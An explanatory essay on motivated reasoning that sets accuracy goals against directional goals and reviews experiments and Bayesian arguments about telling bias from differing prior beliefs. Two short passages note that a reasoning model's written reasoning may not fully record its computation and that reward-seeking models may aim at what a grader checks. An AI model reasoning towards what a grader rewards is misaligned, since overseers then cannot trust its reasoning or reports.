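# Accuracy Goals and Directional Goals in Motivated Reasoning

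## What motivated reasoning is and how it is studied

Motivated reasoning is reasoning whose course depends partly on what the reasoner wants. Psychologists have run experiments on it since at least the 1950s, and economists and cognitive scientists now study it too, on topics ranging from capital punishment and gun control to climate change and video games. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), quotes a much earlier description by Francis Bacon. He wrote in 1620 that once people have settled on an opinion, because it is the accepted one or because it pleases them, they draw everything else in to support it and find ways to dismiss the counterexamples.

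Suppose a woman who drinks four cups of coffee a day reads about a study linking caffeine to a serious illness. She might want to know whether the link is real, because if she gets it wrong, she will either keep up a harmful habit or give up a pleasure for nothing. Psychologists call this an accuracy goal, a wish to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is. Or she might want the study to be wrong, because she likes coffee and does not want to be ill. That is a directional goal, a wish to reach a particular conclusion whether or not it is correct. She may well have both goals at once. An onlooker would have trouble telling which had more influence, since either could lead her to read the methods closely and ask how many people took part.

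Hutmacher and colleagues use the example of such a coffee drinker to ask where the wish comes from. The obvious source is her enjoyment of coffee, but if she drinks it every day she may also think of herself as a coffee drinker, and then the study threatens a small part of her self-image. Some psychologists suspect that specific wishes like hers affect reasoning only through self-image. This is still an open question, partly because similar patterns appear in abstract learning tasks that hardly involve self-image.

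The term "motivated reasoning" has a broad use and a narrow one. In the broad use, all reasoning serves some goal, including the goal of getting the answer right, so the coffee drinker's reasoning is motivated in both versions of the story. The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge wrote in 2006 that "all reasoning is motivated". The psychologist Ziva Kunda also treats accuracy-driven and directional reasoning as two branches of one subject in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the review that gave the field much of its present vocabulary. In the narrow use, the term covers only cases where a strong directional goal outweighs the wish to be accurate and shifts the conclusion in its favor. Hutmacher and colleagues describe this as the usual meaning now, so the term without a qualifier means the directional kind. The difference matters when reading across the literature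 because calling someone's reasoning motivated is a criticism only in the narrow sense.

### Prior beliefs, evidence and bias

A prior belief is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. Evidence is anything that would be more likely to turn up if the claim were true than if it were false, or the other way round. Updating is the move from the old probability to a new one, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. For a claim C and evidence E:

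$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose the coffee drinker starts with a 20% probability that caffeine causes the illness, or odds of 1 to 4. She judges the study's result to be three times as likely if caffeine causes the illness as if it does not. Her odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. A friend who started at 60% and reads the study the same way ends at about 82%. They still disagree, although both updated correctly.

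Bias is a systematic departure from some standard of good judgement, as opposed to a random slip. Directional bias is a systematic shift towards the conclusion the reasoner wants. Suppose the coffee drinker would have counted the same study at three to one if it had been about a drink she never touches, but counts it at only one and a half to one because it is about coffee. She then ends at 27% instead of 43%, and her wish accounts for the difference. People also make systematic mistakes on questions where they have no stake. For instance, they ignore base rates, which are how common things are to begin with. These ordinary reasoning errors don't come from wanting a particular answer.

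The right standard for evaluating evidence is itself in dispute. Hutmacher and colleagues describe one view, that a person with decent reasons for her opinions may sensibly suspect a study that contradicts them. The rival view is that a study's quality doesn't depend on whether the reader likes its result, so she should rate the methods the same either way. An obvious weakness of the first view is that the person may have based her old opinions on evidence she picked because it was agreeable. Experiments can't settle which standard people ought to follow, because they only show which one people do follow.

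When a participant rates the strength of a study at five out of seven, nobody can say what the right rating was. Kunda argues that to detect a directional goal, researchers have to compare people with opposite wishes who see the same message, or people with the same wish who see opposite messages. A difference between the groups suggests that wishes affected at least some ratings, but it doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

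### The dispute over motivation and cognition

Bacon wrote that people might keep an opinion either because it is already the accepted one or because it pleases them. Much of the argument in the 1970s was about whether an experiment could distinguish between these two reasons. Kunda writes that early researchers assumed people can believe things because they want to believe them. Their critics, chiefly Dale Miller and Michael Ross in 1975 and Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross in 1980, replied that prior beliefs and expectations could explain every result without motives.

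Much of the debate was over the self-serving bias, people's tendency to credit themselves for successes and blame circumstances for failures. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) describes how expectations alone could produce this bias, without any desire to feel good about oneself. For example, a student might expect to pass an exam because she is able and has studied. If she passes, she has nothing new to explain, so she credits the ability and study that made her confident. If she fails, she is surprised and looks for a cause. She already had good reason to rule out low ability and too little work, so she is unlikely to settle on either and blames the exam instead.

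Some of the evidence fits this account. Several early studies found more self-serving bias in men than in women, but they used tasks such as dart games, at which the men probably expected to do well. When researchers chose tasks at which women expected to excel and men did not, the women showed more bias.

The critics also argued that it was simpler not to assume both kinds of process, since psychologists had good independent evidence for the cognitive ones and, they thought, none for the motivational ones. By 1982 Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi had concluded that neither side could win the dispute, at least in research on how people explain events, because a theorist could devise a cognitive or a motivational explanation for any finding.

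Physiological evidence did much to break the deadlock. In a standard experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own views, people freely agree to argue for a position they oppose, and afterwards their attitude moves somewhat towards it. Kunda reports that a tranquilliser, which reduces bodily arousal, eliminates this shift, and that the shift shrinks when people attribute their arousal to an outside cause. Prior beliefs alone don't explain why arousal would matter. Looking back on the dispute in *Motivation and Social Cognition*, Arie Kruglanski (2001) found this sort of evidence persuasive. He points out that Miller and Ross, the critics of 1975, went on in separate research to produce some of the best evidence for motives. In a 1976 study by Miller, described by Shepperd and colleagues, people explained their results more self-servingly when they believed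 the test was well validated than when they believed it was new and unproven. Still, the arousal findings come from one rather narrow kind of experiment. They make it hard to deny that motives sometimes matter, but they leave open whether motives mattered in any of the other disputed studies.

The second change was that Kruglanski's group, and then Kunda, asked how a motive could act through ordinary thinking. The earlier debate had treated motive and thinking as rival causes. In Kruglanski's account of everyday judgement, which he calls lay epistemic theory, what a person wants affects how long she considers evidence and how much weight she gives each piece. She stops sooner if what she hears early on is what she hoped to hear than if it is the opposite. Her existing beliefs determine what counts as evidence, through assumptions of the form "if this, then that". In his example, a pronouncement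 by Nostradamus is evidence about the future of the restaurant trade for anyone who assumes that what Nostradamus foretells will happen. Kunda emphasises memory. In her account, people search their memory for beliefs and rules that support the conclusion they want, and accept it only if they can assemble a reasonable-looking case.

Kunda also considered that a wish might only prompt people to ask themselves a leading question, such as "Is this study flawed?" Ordinary habits would then bias the answer, because people who test a hypothesis tend to look for instances that fit it. In one experiment, the wording of a question was enough to change what people recalled about themselves. Those who had to say whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted things than those who had to say whether they were introverted. If motives do nothing more than prompt such questions, wanting a conclusion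 differs very little from expecting it. Kunda thought the evidence available in 1990 could not rule this out.

Shepperd and colleagues report that researchers have come to see motivation versus cognition as a false dichotomy. That seems right in general, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a wish or a prior belief produced a particular result. The two are hard to separate because people often already believe what they want to be true. Hutmacher and colleagues still count this among the field's unsolved problems.

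### The two basic manipulations

To study either goal, experimenters have to create it in participants. Kunda explains that researchers create an accuracy goal by raising the stakes of a wrong judgement without making any one conclusion more attractive. They tell participants that someone will evaluate their answers, that they will have to justify them, or that their verdict will affect another person's life.

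Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 trainee teachers. They varied time pressure and how much participants had to fear from being evaluated and found wrong. They looked for three errors: giving too much weight to the first things one learns about a person, letting ethnic stereotypes influence a judgement, and sticking too close to an initial number. Kunda reports that all three errors shrank when participants had more reason to fear a mistake. Time pressure made such errors worse.

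To give people a directional goal, experimenters make one conclusion more rewarding or more pleasant than the others. In a 1951 experiment by the psychologist Marks, children guessed whether they would draw a picture card from a pack. In one condition a picture earned them a point, and in another it lost them a point. The children knew the proportion of picture cards and took it into account, but more of them predicted a picture when pictures earned a point.

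In a later experiment by Kunda and William Klein, all participants saw the same man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Those who expected to be his partner in a trivia game rated his ability higher than those who expected to play against him. The prospective opponents still rated him above average, but they also rated the average student's ability at the game higher than the partners did and gave luck a larger role, both of which make a perfect score less impressive.

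This design is much less open to the objections that critics raised in the 1970s. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so the two groups should have held the same prior beliefs on average. Learning that a man would be their opponent also gave participants no information about how much history he knew.

Many researchers take the simpler approach of recruiting people who already have a stake in the conclusion. In 1965 Kassarjian and Cohen found that the US Surgeon General's report on smoking persuaded smokers less than it persuaded non-smokers. But smokers may have thought smoking fairly safe before they heard of the report, so their prior beliefs could explain the difference. Any comparison of people who do and don't drink coffee has the same problem, so in a 1987 caffeine experiment Kunda added groups that should have shared the coffee drinkers' beliefs but had less at stake.

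Hutmacher and colleagues distinguish studies of motivated reasoning by whether they measure what people remember, what they choose to read or watch, or how they judge the evidence in front of them. One meta-analysis found that people remember information that supports their views slightly better, and another found that they prefer to expose themselves to it. Memory and exposure are hard to interpret because someone defending a view also has a reason to seek out and remember opposing arguments in order to answer them, so a result in either direction could pass for motivated reasoning. Judgements of evidence are easier to interpret, and researchers have studied them the most.

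A manipulation meant to create either an accuracy goal or a directional goal can also create the other. People who expect to go on a date with someone want that person to be nice, but they also want to know what the person is really like. In one study, people paid closer attention to their prospective date and remembered more, yet still liked the date better than the other people they had watched. Kunda took this as a sign that they had both goals. In 1990 she knew of no serious attempt to set the two goals against each other in one experiment.

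### Reasoning models and reward

Some AI systems also reason in writing, and the way training shapes that reasoning can be compared with the way goals shape human reasoning. A reasoning model is a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The model generates its answer from an input that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can change the answer, though it may not be a complete record of the computation behind it. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning. The model produces several attempts at a problem, and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives each attempt a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and this process repeats many times. Reward differs from a payment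 in a psychology experiment, which participants hear about beforehand and may try harder to earn. The reward changes the model after the attempt, and would do so even if nothing inside the model represented the reward.

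## What makes a goal an accuracy goal or a directional goal

Kunda defines a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". People with an accuracy goal want "an accurate conclusion, whatever it may be", while people with a directional goal want "a particular, directional conclusion". She claims that people with an accuracy goal use the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate to the problem, while those with a directional goal use the ones they consider most likely to yield the conclusion they want.

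The word "consider" matters in both halves of that claim. Someone who sincerely wants the right answer may choose a bad method because she thinks it is a good one, and a directional goal can lead someone to a better method than she would otherwise use. The cab problem, a standard puzzle in research on judgement, illustrates the second case. A witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. If 15% of the town's cabs are green and the witness is right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 41% that the car was green, but most people ignore the base rate and rely only on the witness. Ginossar and Trope asked some participants to answer as though they were the green company's lawyer. Kunda reports that these participants did use the base rate, and that they gave much lower estimates when it was low. Taking the company's side moved them towards the correct answer.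 Their goal was still directional, because that depends on what a person wants and not on whether the answer is correct.

### Stopping elsewhere or thinking differently

In 1980 Kruglanski had drawn much the same distinction, calling the accuracy goal a fear of invalidity and the directional goal a need for a specific conclusion. He holds that people generate hypotheses and check them against evidence until the process "freezes" and they settle on an answer. Fear of invalidity delays the freezing, so people consider more alternatives and more evidence. A need for a specific conclusion also affects when they stop. Kunda takes this to imply that people with different goals follow essentially the same line of thought but stop at different points. She agrees that goals change how long people think, but she holds that goals can also lead them to use different beliefs and rules.

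Goals seem to affect what comes to mind first, not just when people stop reasoning. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led participants to believe that either introverts or extraverts do better in life, then asked for memories of their own behaviour. Those told that introverts do better were more likely to report an introverted memory first. In a second study, they were also quicker to recall introverted memories and slower to recall extraverted ones. Participants may have wanted to present themselves as introverts, but recall speed is harder to fake than the choice of which memories to report.

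There is also good evidence that goals affect how long people keep thinking. *Motivated Thinking*, a handbook chapter by Molden and Higgins, describes experiments by Peter Ditto and colleagues in which people spent longer on unfavourable evidence than on favourable evidence and thought of more reasons why it might be unreliable. When the researchers prevented this extra effort by keeping people's minds busy, participants became much less critical. In another experiment, the researchers told all participants that they had tested positive for a made-up enzyme. Those who believed the enzyme was good for them apparently saw no need to think about the test's false-positive rate, since they judged the test highly valid whether the rate was 10% or 0.05%. Those who believed the enzyme was harmful largely dismissed the test at 10% and trusted it only somewhat more at 0.05%.

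Hutmacher and colleagues call these the quality and quantity accounts of motivated reasoning and point out that both can be true. The cab experiment fits either account, because the "lawyers" may have searched for a rule that helped their client or just thought harder than other participants and come across the base rate. Deciding between the accounts would require knowing whether the "lawyers" also used the base rate when it counted against the company, and Kunda notes that the design doesn't show this.

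### The need for a justification

On Kunda's account, people who want to reach a particular conclusion have to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. If they can't, they give up the conclusion, however much they wanted it.

The bias arises in the search for material. Pyszczynski and Greenberg, whose account of self-serving explanations is close to Kunda's, wrote of an "illusion of objectivity". People don't notice that their goal has guided the search, that they have retrieved only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to. Every step of the resulting argument may be sound. A coffee drinker who objects that the caffeine study shows only a correlation may be right, but she might never have thought of the objection if the study had found that coffee was good for her.

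In several experiments, people stopped short of the belief that would suit them best. In a 1959 dissonance study, Festinger and Carlsmith induced participants to describe a boring task as very enjoyable, intriguing and exciting. These participants later rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, while participants who had not described it this way rated it at −0.45. Their opinion had improved but was still far from what they had said. Sanitioso and colleagues selected strong introverts and strong extraverts in advance. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted after learning that extraversion was beneficial, but the extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did.

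People also seem to need information that they can interpret in favour of the conclusion they want. In a study by Omoto and Borgida, white men who expected to date a white woman rated her no more favourably than did men who expected only a brief meeting. They knew little about her beyond her tastes in things like food and colours. In earlier studies with richer descriptions, people had liked a prospective date more than they liked others. Similarly, Dunning and colleagues found that people are more likely to think themselves above average on vague traits, such as sensitivity, than on precise ones. This tendency weakens when they have to use a fixed definition of the trait.

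Kunda admits that this evidence is indirect. Participants in the dissonance studies, for example, might have been compromising between the attitude they now wanted and a wish to keep the old one. The finding that best fits an illusion of objectivity comes from a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston. People tend to judge research more harshly when it contradicts their views, and telling participants to be objective and unbiased did not change this. Asking them how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite eliminated the difference. This makes sense if participants thought they were already being objective, because they would then have seen nothing to correct when told to be objective.

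A conclusion that someone can justify may still do them more harm than good. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of athletic talent. Believing in one's ability may help one keep training, but believing oneself highly talented is of little use if the first attempt to show it will prove the belief wrong.

### Reversing the truth

One way to classify a goal is to ask whether the reasoner would want the opposite conclusion if the truth were the opposite. It is an accuracy goal if she would, and a directional goal if she would want the same conclusion either way. Suppose the coffee drinker is considering the claim C, that caffeine is harmless. Let *a* be the value she puts on being right and *d* the value she puts on concluding that C is true.

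| | C is true | C is false |
|---|---|---|
| She concludes C | *a* + *d* | *d* |
| She rejects C | 0 | *a* |

With only an accuracy goal, *d* is zero and the better row changes with the truth. With only a directional goal, *a* is zero and the top row is better in both columns. When she has both goals and thinks C has probability *p*, concluding C is worth *pa* + *d* to her and rejecting it is worth (1 − *p*)*a*. She therefore does better by concluding C whenever

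$$p > \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d}{a}\right)$$

If *a* is 4 and *d* is 2, a 25% probability that C is true is enough for her to prefer C. If *d* is at least as large as *a*, she prefers C however improbable it is. This describes only what she wants, and on Kunda's account she would still have to find a justification for C.

Asking people to apply the test to themselves is not much use, because someone under an illusion of objectivity will sincerely answer that she only wants the truth. Looking at what she stands to gain from each conclusion works better, though her stake can be hard to determine.

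A juror who thinks that convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one will vote to convict only if she thinks the probability of guilt is above 90%. She has an accuracy goal because she wants to convict the defendant if he is guilty and acquit him if he is innocent, though she may look biased towards him because she treats one mistake as worse than the other. Her goal would be directional if her dread of a wrongful conviction made her read the evidence as weaker than it is.

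A defence lawyer has to argue for her client whether or not he did it, so her goal when she speaks in court is directional. In private, she needs a realistic estimate of the chance of conviction so that she can advise him on whether to accept a plea bargain. She therefore has a different goal for each task. This difference is also a reason to be cautious about the cab experiment, because participants who played the lawyer may have reported what a lawyer would say rather than what they thought themselves.

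A fan who bets on the home team wants it to win, but that is a wish about the match, and the test concerns his conclusions. While choosing his bet, he has a reason to be accurate, because if the visitors are going to win, he would rather back them. He may also enjoy expecting a home win, whichever team is stronger. Once he has bet, a better forecast is worth much less to him, but any pleasure in expecting a win remains. Gilovich studied how fans explain results after a match. When he drew their attention to a fluke that might have decided the match, fans of the losing team regained their faith in it, while fans of the winning team were hardly affected. When there had been no fluke, the losing fans lost faith, as Kunda's account would predict if they had found no respectable excuse. The two groups probably also had different beliefs about the teams beforehand, so the study doesn't show that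 their wishes were responsible.

Whether a scientist who wants her theory confirmed has an accuracy goal or a directional goal depends on why she wants it confirmed. If she wants a lasting reputation, she has reason to find out soon if the theory is false. If she needs a positive result for next year's grant application, she wants confirmation whether or not the theory is true. Molden and Higgins describe work by Tetlock in which people whose preferred theory had made a failed prediction thought of ways the prediction had almost come true, but didn't ask how successful predictions had almost failed. That looks directional, although an impartial person would also look for an explanation of a surprising result.

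The goal of looking well informed is harder still to classify because it depends on the audience. To impress a quizmaster who has the answers, someone needs to be right, and she would want to give a different answer if the truth were different, so her wish to impress works as an accuracy goal. Among friends who all believe the same myth, she may look better informed by repeating it, and the same wish then works as a directional goal. Reward-seeking in language models, meaning acting on beliefs about what a grader will reward, can likewise be either kind of goal, depending on what the grader checks.

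### Neighbouring motives

Impression motivation is the wish to please or impress a listener. According to Molden and Higgins, people who have to justify a judgement may aim for accuracy when they don't know what the audience thinks, but may shift towards trying to please the audience when they do. A researcher who announces her own view before asking participants to justify theirs may therefore give them a directional goal by accident.

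Defence motivation, the wish to protect one's self-image, is directional because people want to think well of themselves whatever the facts. But the conclusion they need can change with the threat. Markus and Kunda made some participants feel extremely unusual and others extremely ordinary. People dislike both feelings, and each group was then relatively quick to accept adjectives that described them as the opposite. A goal about a particular topic can also be a means of protecting one's self-image. Steele and Liu found that the attitude shift in dissonance experiments disappears when people have another way to boost their self-image. Apparently the participants changed their attitude mainly to avoid the conclusion that they had acted foolishly.

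The need for closure is the wish for a firm answer, whichever it is. Kruglanski contrasts this need for "nonspecific" closure with needs for specific closures, which are directional goals. *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), which he wrote with Donna Webster, describes the need both as a stable difference between people and as a state that situations can induce. Experimenters have induced it with time pressure, dull tasks and noisy rooms. The reversal test has to be worded differently here, because someone who just wants the matter settled doesn't care whether her answer is true, but doesn't prefer either answer in advance. Molden and Higgins therefore class closure with accuracy as a nondirectional motive, even though the wish to be accurate tends to prolong the search for information and the wish for closure tends to shorten it.

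A need for closure can look just like a directional goal. Kruglanski, Webster and Klem paired people to discuss the verdict in a mock trial. Each person first read a legal analysis of the case, not knowing that their partner's analysis supported a different verdict. Participants with a high need for closure said they would prefer a partner who was easy to persuade, and they stubbornly defended their initial verdict in the discussion. When such participants were given no legal analysis, and so had no clear opinion at first, they wanted a persuasive partner and moved towards that partner's view. Participants with a high need for closure evidently didn't care much which verdict they reached. Those who read an analysis would presumably have defended the other verdict just as firmly if they had read the other analysis.

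The goal of saving effort can also be nondirectional, if it only makes people stop thinking early. It becomes directional when one particular conclusion would mean less work. Sanitioso and Kunda asked participants how many athletic competitions they would want to watch before predicting the athletes' final ranking. Some expected watching to take a lot of effort, others little. Only the high-effort group used the principle that several competitions together predict much better than a single one. This principle can justify watching fewer competitions, because if accuracy rises steeply with each extra one, a few are enough. That conclusion was convenient for the high-effort group, but as in the cab experiment, they may simply have thought harder and found a good rule.

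### One scale or two

Researchers disagree about whether a stronger directional goal necessarily means a weaker accuracy goal. One view places the two goals on a single scale, so that the more someone wants a particular conclusion, the less she cares about being right. Hutmacher and colleagues cite *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) as an example of this view, although that article is mainly about whether common experiments isolate political motives. In *Exploring the Uncertain Role of Accuracy Goals in the Selection and Processing of Information*, Ahn (2024) attributes a similar position to the political scientist James Druckman, who uses accuracy goals as the point of comparison for directional ones.

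Hutmacher and colleagues argue that the two goals are separate and can both be strong at once, because people often have several goals at the same time, including contradictory ones. Lodge and Taber had already built a scheme on this idea in 2000, in *Three Steps toward a Theory of Motivated Political Reasoning*. As Ahn describes it, "classic rationalists" have a strong accuracy goal and a weak directional one, and "partisan reasoners" have the reverse. A single scale could include those two types, but not the scheme's other two, "intuitive scientists", who have both goals strongly, and the apathetic, who have neither. Lodge and Taber's later article, *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, describes a tension between the drive for accuracy and the drive to keep one's beliefs, which suggests that both are active at once.

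If accuracy and directional goals are opposite ends of one scale, people who report a stronger accuracy goal should report a weaker directional goal. *Motivated reasoning and public opinion perception*, a 2011 article by Lilach Nir, tested the two goals as separate influences, and Ahn reports that they were positively correlated. A positive correlation counts against the one-scale view if the measures captured the goals properly. The correlation doesn't show that one goal strengthens the other, because people who follow politics closely might care more both about being right and about their own side being right.

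Experiments in which people are both attentive and biased, like the one on prospective dates, are weaker evidence for two scales than they seem. Leeper and Slothuus (2014), in a review of how parties influence citizens, treat the type of motivation and the amount of effort as separate factors. If they are right, a person could have a purely directional goal and work hard at it. Her close attention would then be little evidence of whether she also wanted to be accurate.

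The views also differ on what happens when someone gains a stronger reason to be accurate. On a single scale, any increase in the accuracy goal reduces the directional goal, and a large enough increase removes it along with the bias it caused. With two scales, the directional goal can stay as strong as before. In the example with *a* at 4 and *d* at 2, doubling the value of being right raises how probable it must be that caffeine is harmless before the coffee drinker prefers to call it harmless, from 25% to 37.5%. This is closer to the impartial 50%, but no finite increase in *a* raises the threshold to 50% while *d* stays at 2. The calculation assumes that a stronger accuracy goal always reduces the bias, but Kunda conjectured that it might sometimes increase the bias by making people work harder on their justifications.

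## How to tell a biased reasoner from one with different prior beliefs

The best-known experiment on directional bias is about the death penalty. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) proposed that people with strong opinions accept supporting evidence at face value and look for faults in opposing evidence. If so, two opposed groups who read the same mixed evidence should end up further apart.

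Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm, consistent views, half of them for capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up. One found that capital punishment deters murder, and the other found that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared different states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. For each study, the students first saw a card with only the result, and then read about the method, some criticisms of it and replies to them. They rated the study on scales from −8 to 8 and reported how far their own views had moved. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reproduce the averages:

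| | Supporters of capital punishment | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in support for capital punishment | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Opponents of capital punishment didn't think much of either study, but they were considerably harsher about the one they disagreed with. Kunda notes that the students gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample or a missing control, but that whether they raised them depended on the study's conclusion. After seeing only the result cards, both groups reported that their views had shifted toward each result. Their views moved apart only after they read the details, when supporters reported that even the study that found no deterrence had left them slightly more in favour of capital punishment.

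Kunda counts this as evidence that goals affect how people evaluate research. But she concedes that each group may simply have found one of the two studies less plausible because of its members' prior beliefs.

### Why a truth-seeking reader may judge studies unequally

Suppose that half of all studies are sound. A sound study reports the truth 90% of the time, and an unsound one 50% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. A reader who gives some claim an 80% probability comes across a study that finds the claim false. If the study is sound, the chance of that finding, by her lights, was 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26%. If it is unsound, the chance was 50%. She should therefore suspect that it is unsound:

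$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{finds the claim false}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.26}{0.5 \times 0.26 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 34\%$$

For a reader who gave the claim a 20% chance of being true, the 26% becomes 74%, and the study is about 60% likely to be sound. One reader trusts the study much less than the other does, even though neither wants the claim to be true or false.

Both readers still become less confident in the claim after a negative finding. A study of unknown quality is right 70% of the time, the average of 90% and 50%, so a negative finding multiplies anyone's odds on the claim by 3/7. The first reader's confidence falls from 80% to 63%, and the second's from 20% to about 10%.

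If the first reader then sees a second, independent study that finds the claim true, her odds rise by a factor of 7/3, which returns her to 80%. She now thinks the welcome study is 55% likely to be sound and the unwelcome one 26%. So someone can rate two studies very differently with no net change in her belief in the claim.

Different prior beliefs can also explain extra scrutiny. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them and judge them weaker. But a reader with limited time and no stake in the matter would also have good reason to check surprising arguments first, since they are more likely to contain a mistake.

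Movement in opposite directions is harder to explain this way, because in the example the two studies cancel out for everyone. But it can also come from an ordinary reasoning error, without any wish to reach a particular conclusion. Suppose the first reader uses her prior to rate the unwelcome study at 34% and the welcome one at 60%, then uses those ratings to decide how far each study should move her. She has counted her prior twice, and she ends at about 87%. A reader who started at 20% and made the same mistake would end at about 13%.

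### Whether the readers really moved apart

It is doubtful that the students in 1979 polarised at all. They reported how their own views had changed, which people may not judge well. Several later teams instead measured attitudes before and after the reading, and Guess and Coppock write that none of these replications found polarisation on that measure. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) did find it on capital punishment when they asked people to report their own change. Averages can hide changes in individuals, and Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that a few people do move from a moderate position to an extreme one after mixed evidence. They distinguished these people from those who began neutral and only took a side.

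Guess and Coppock also repeated the original procedure with 118 people online in 2014. Supporters rated the agreeable study about 3.2 points better than the disagreeable one, opponents rated it 2.8 points better, and both groups again reported changes in their views that moved them further apart. This reproduced the original result, but Guess and Coppock think the design can't support the conclusion, because everyone read the same mixed pair of studies and there was no comparison group to show the evidence's effect.

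They therefore randomly assigned other participants to read different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Supporters and opponents both changed their beliefs in the direction of the evidence they read. Among people with extreme attitudes, each study against deterrence lowered belief in it by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Each study in favour raised it by about 0.15 points, too little to distinguish from zero in a group of that size. These readers look a lot like the two in the worked example, who criticised the same study unequally and still updated in the same direction.

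### The case against inferring motives

In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, a draft of an article published in 2019, Druckman and McGrath (2018) extend the objection to a whole field. They set a demanding standard of proof, under which a researcher has to show that a person had a directional goal and that this goal shaped how she handled the evidence. They argue that people who want only the truth can differ widely in whom they trust, since Bayes' rule doesn't determine how credible a source is. In one experiment, a message about the scientific consensus raised belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and among less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans might have been defending a belief they liked, or they might have sincerely distrusted climate scientists.

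Distrust of scientists may itself come from wanting a certain conclusion. Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, models a person who wants certain conclusions and also wants to be accurate. In that model, people with different directional motives come to different views about whether the media are biased. If distrust of scientists arises the same way, explaining a person's reasoning by their distrust leaves open whether a directional motive produced the distrust. Druckman and McGrath can accept this, because they claim only that the climate data fit either explanation, not that directional reasoning is rare.

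They also argue that an accuracy goal can explain backlash, where a message moves people away from its conclusion. Someone who thinks a speaker is well informed but has opposed interests may sensibly do the opposite of what the speaker recommends. This might explain an experiment in which three of eight messages calling for government action on climate change reduced Republicans' support for it. The explanation fits poorly with the messages whose speaker was a former Republican congressman, and it would need evidence that listeners saw the speaker as an opponent.

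Druckman and McGrath seem too strict in holding that, when someone wants to be accurate, her prior belief about the question has no bearing on whether she rates a report as good or bad. Her prior should not affect how far the report shifts her odds, which was a factor of 3/7 for both readers in the example, but it can reasonably affect how she rates the report's quality. Many experiments measure that rating, and researchers who applied the strict rule to them would infer directional goals in readers who have none.

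Tappin and colleagues make a related argument against two common experimental designs. In "outcome switching", participants read identical methods with either a politically welcome or an unwelcome result. In "party cues", they read identical information with an endorsement from one side or the other. Randomly assigning participants to a version isolates the effect of motives only if the version affects reasoning through motives alone, a condition called excludability. Tappin and colleagues argue that these designs often violate it. Changing a study's result also changes how surprising it is. If everyone in an outcome-switching experiment initially thought a claim was 80% likely to be true, those who read that the study found it false would rate the study 34% likely to be sound, and those who read that the study found it true would rate it 60%, with no motive involved. Similarly, a party's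 endorsement gives voters information about what a policy probably contains.

Researchers could try to improve these designs by measuring prior beliefs and comparing people who share them. This helps, but asking only about the claim itself will miss related beliefs, such as whether researchers in that area are honest. Dan Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project offers another approach, which is to test partisans on new issues, where they have no meaningful priors. If people fit evidence to their group's outlook, and not just to what they already think, partisans should disagree about the evidence even on these issues. Such disagreement would be evidence against the simplest prior-belief explanation, but people bring old beliefs to new issues, including beliefs about which sources are usually right.

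### When a tilted belief looks like a different prior

Andrew Little has also worked out the problem formally, and Little and Nunnari (2025) build an experiment on it in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* They point out that someone who believes a claim because she wants to believe it responds to news in much the same way as someone who believes it on good evidence.

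A simple version shows why. Suppose a wish multiplies whatever odds the evidence supports by a constant *k*. Then

$$\text{believed odds} = k \times \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose a reader wants a claim to be true, and this wish multiplies the odds she gives it by *k*. An unbiased reader whose prior odds were *k* times as high would reach the same belief from any evidence. For example, if the first reader's evidence supports odds of 1 to 1 and *k* is 4, she believes the claim at 80%. If a study then finds the claim false and her evidence now supports odds of 3 to 7, her own odds become 12 to 7, or 63%. An unbiased reader who started at 80% would also end up at 63% after the same study. Showing them more studies therefore can't distinguish them. A researcher has to find out what the first reader would have believed without the wish, or change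 the wish and see whether her belief changes too.

A wish might instead affect the weight of each piece of evidence, as with the coffee drinker who counted a three-to-one study at one and a half to one. In the long run she would differ from an unbiased person, because evenly balanced evidence would slowly move her towards the conclusion she wants. To detect her bias, though, someone has to know that the study really was worth three to one. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) make this point about political beliefs. They argue that discarding information far from one's prior may be rational, so a researcher needs some notion of how much people ought to update.

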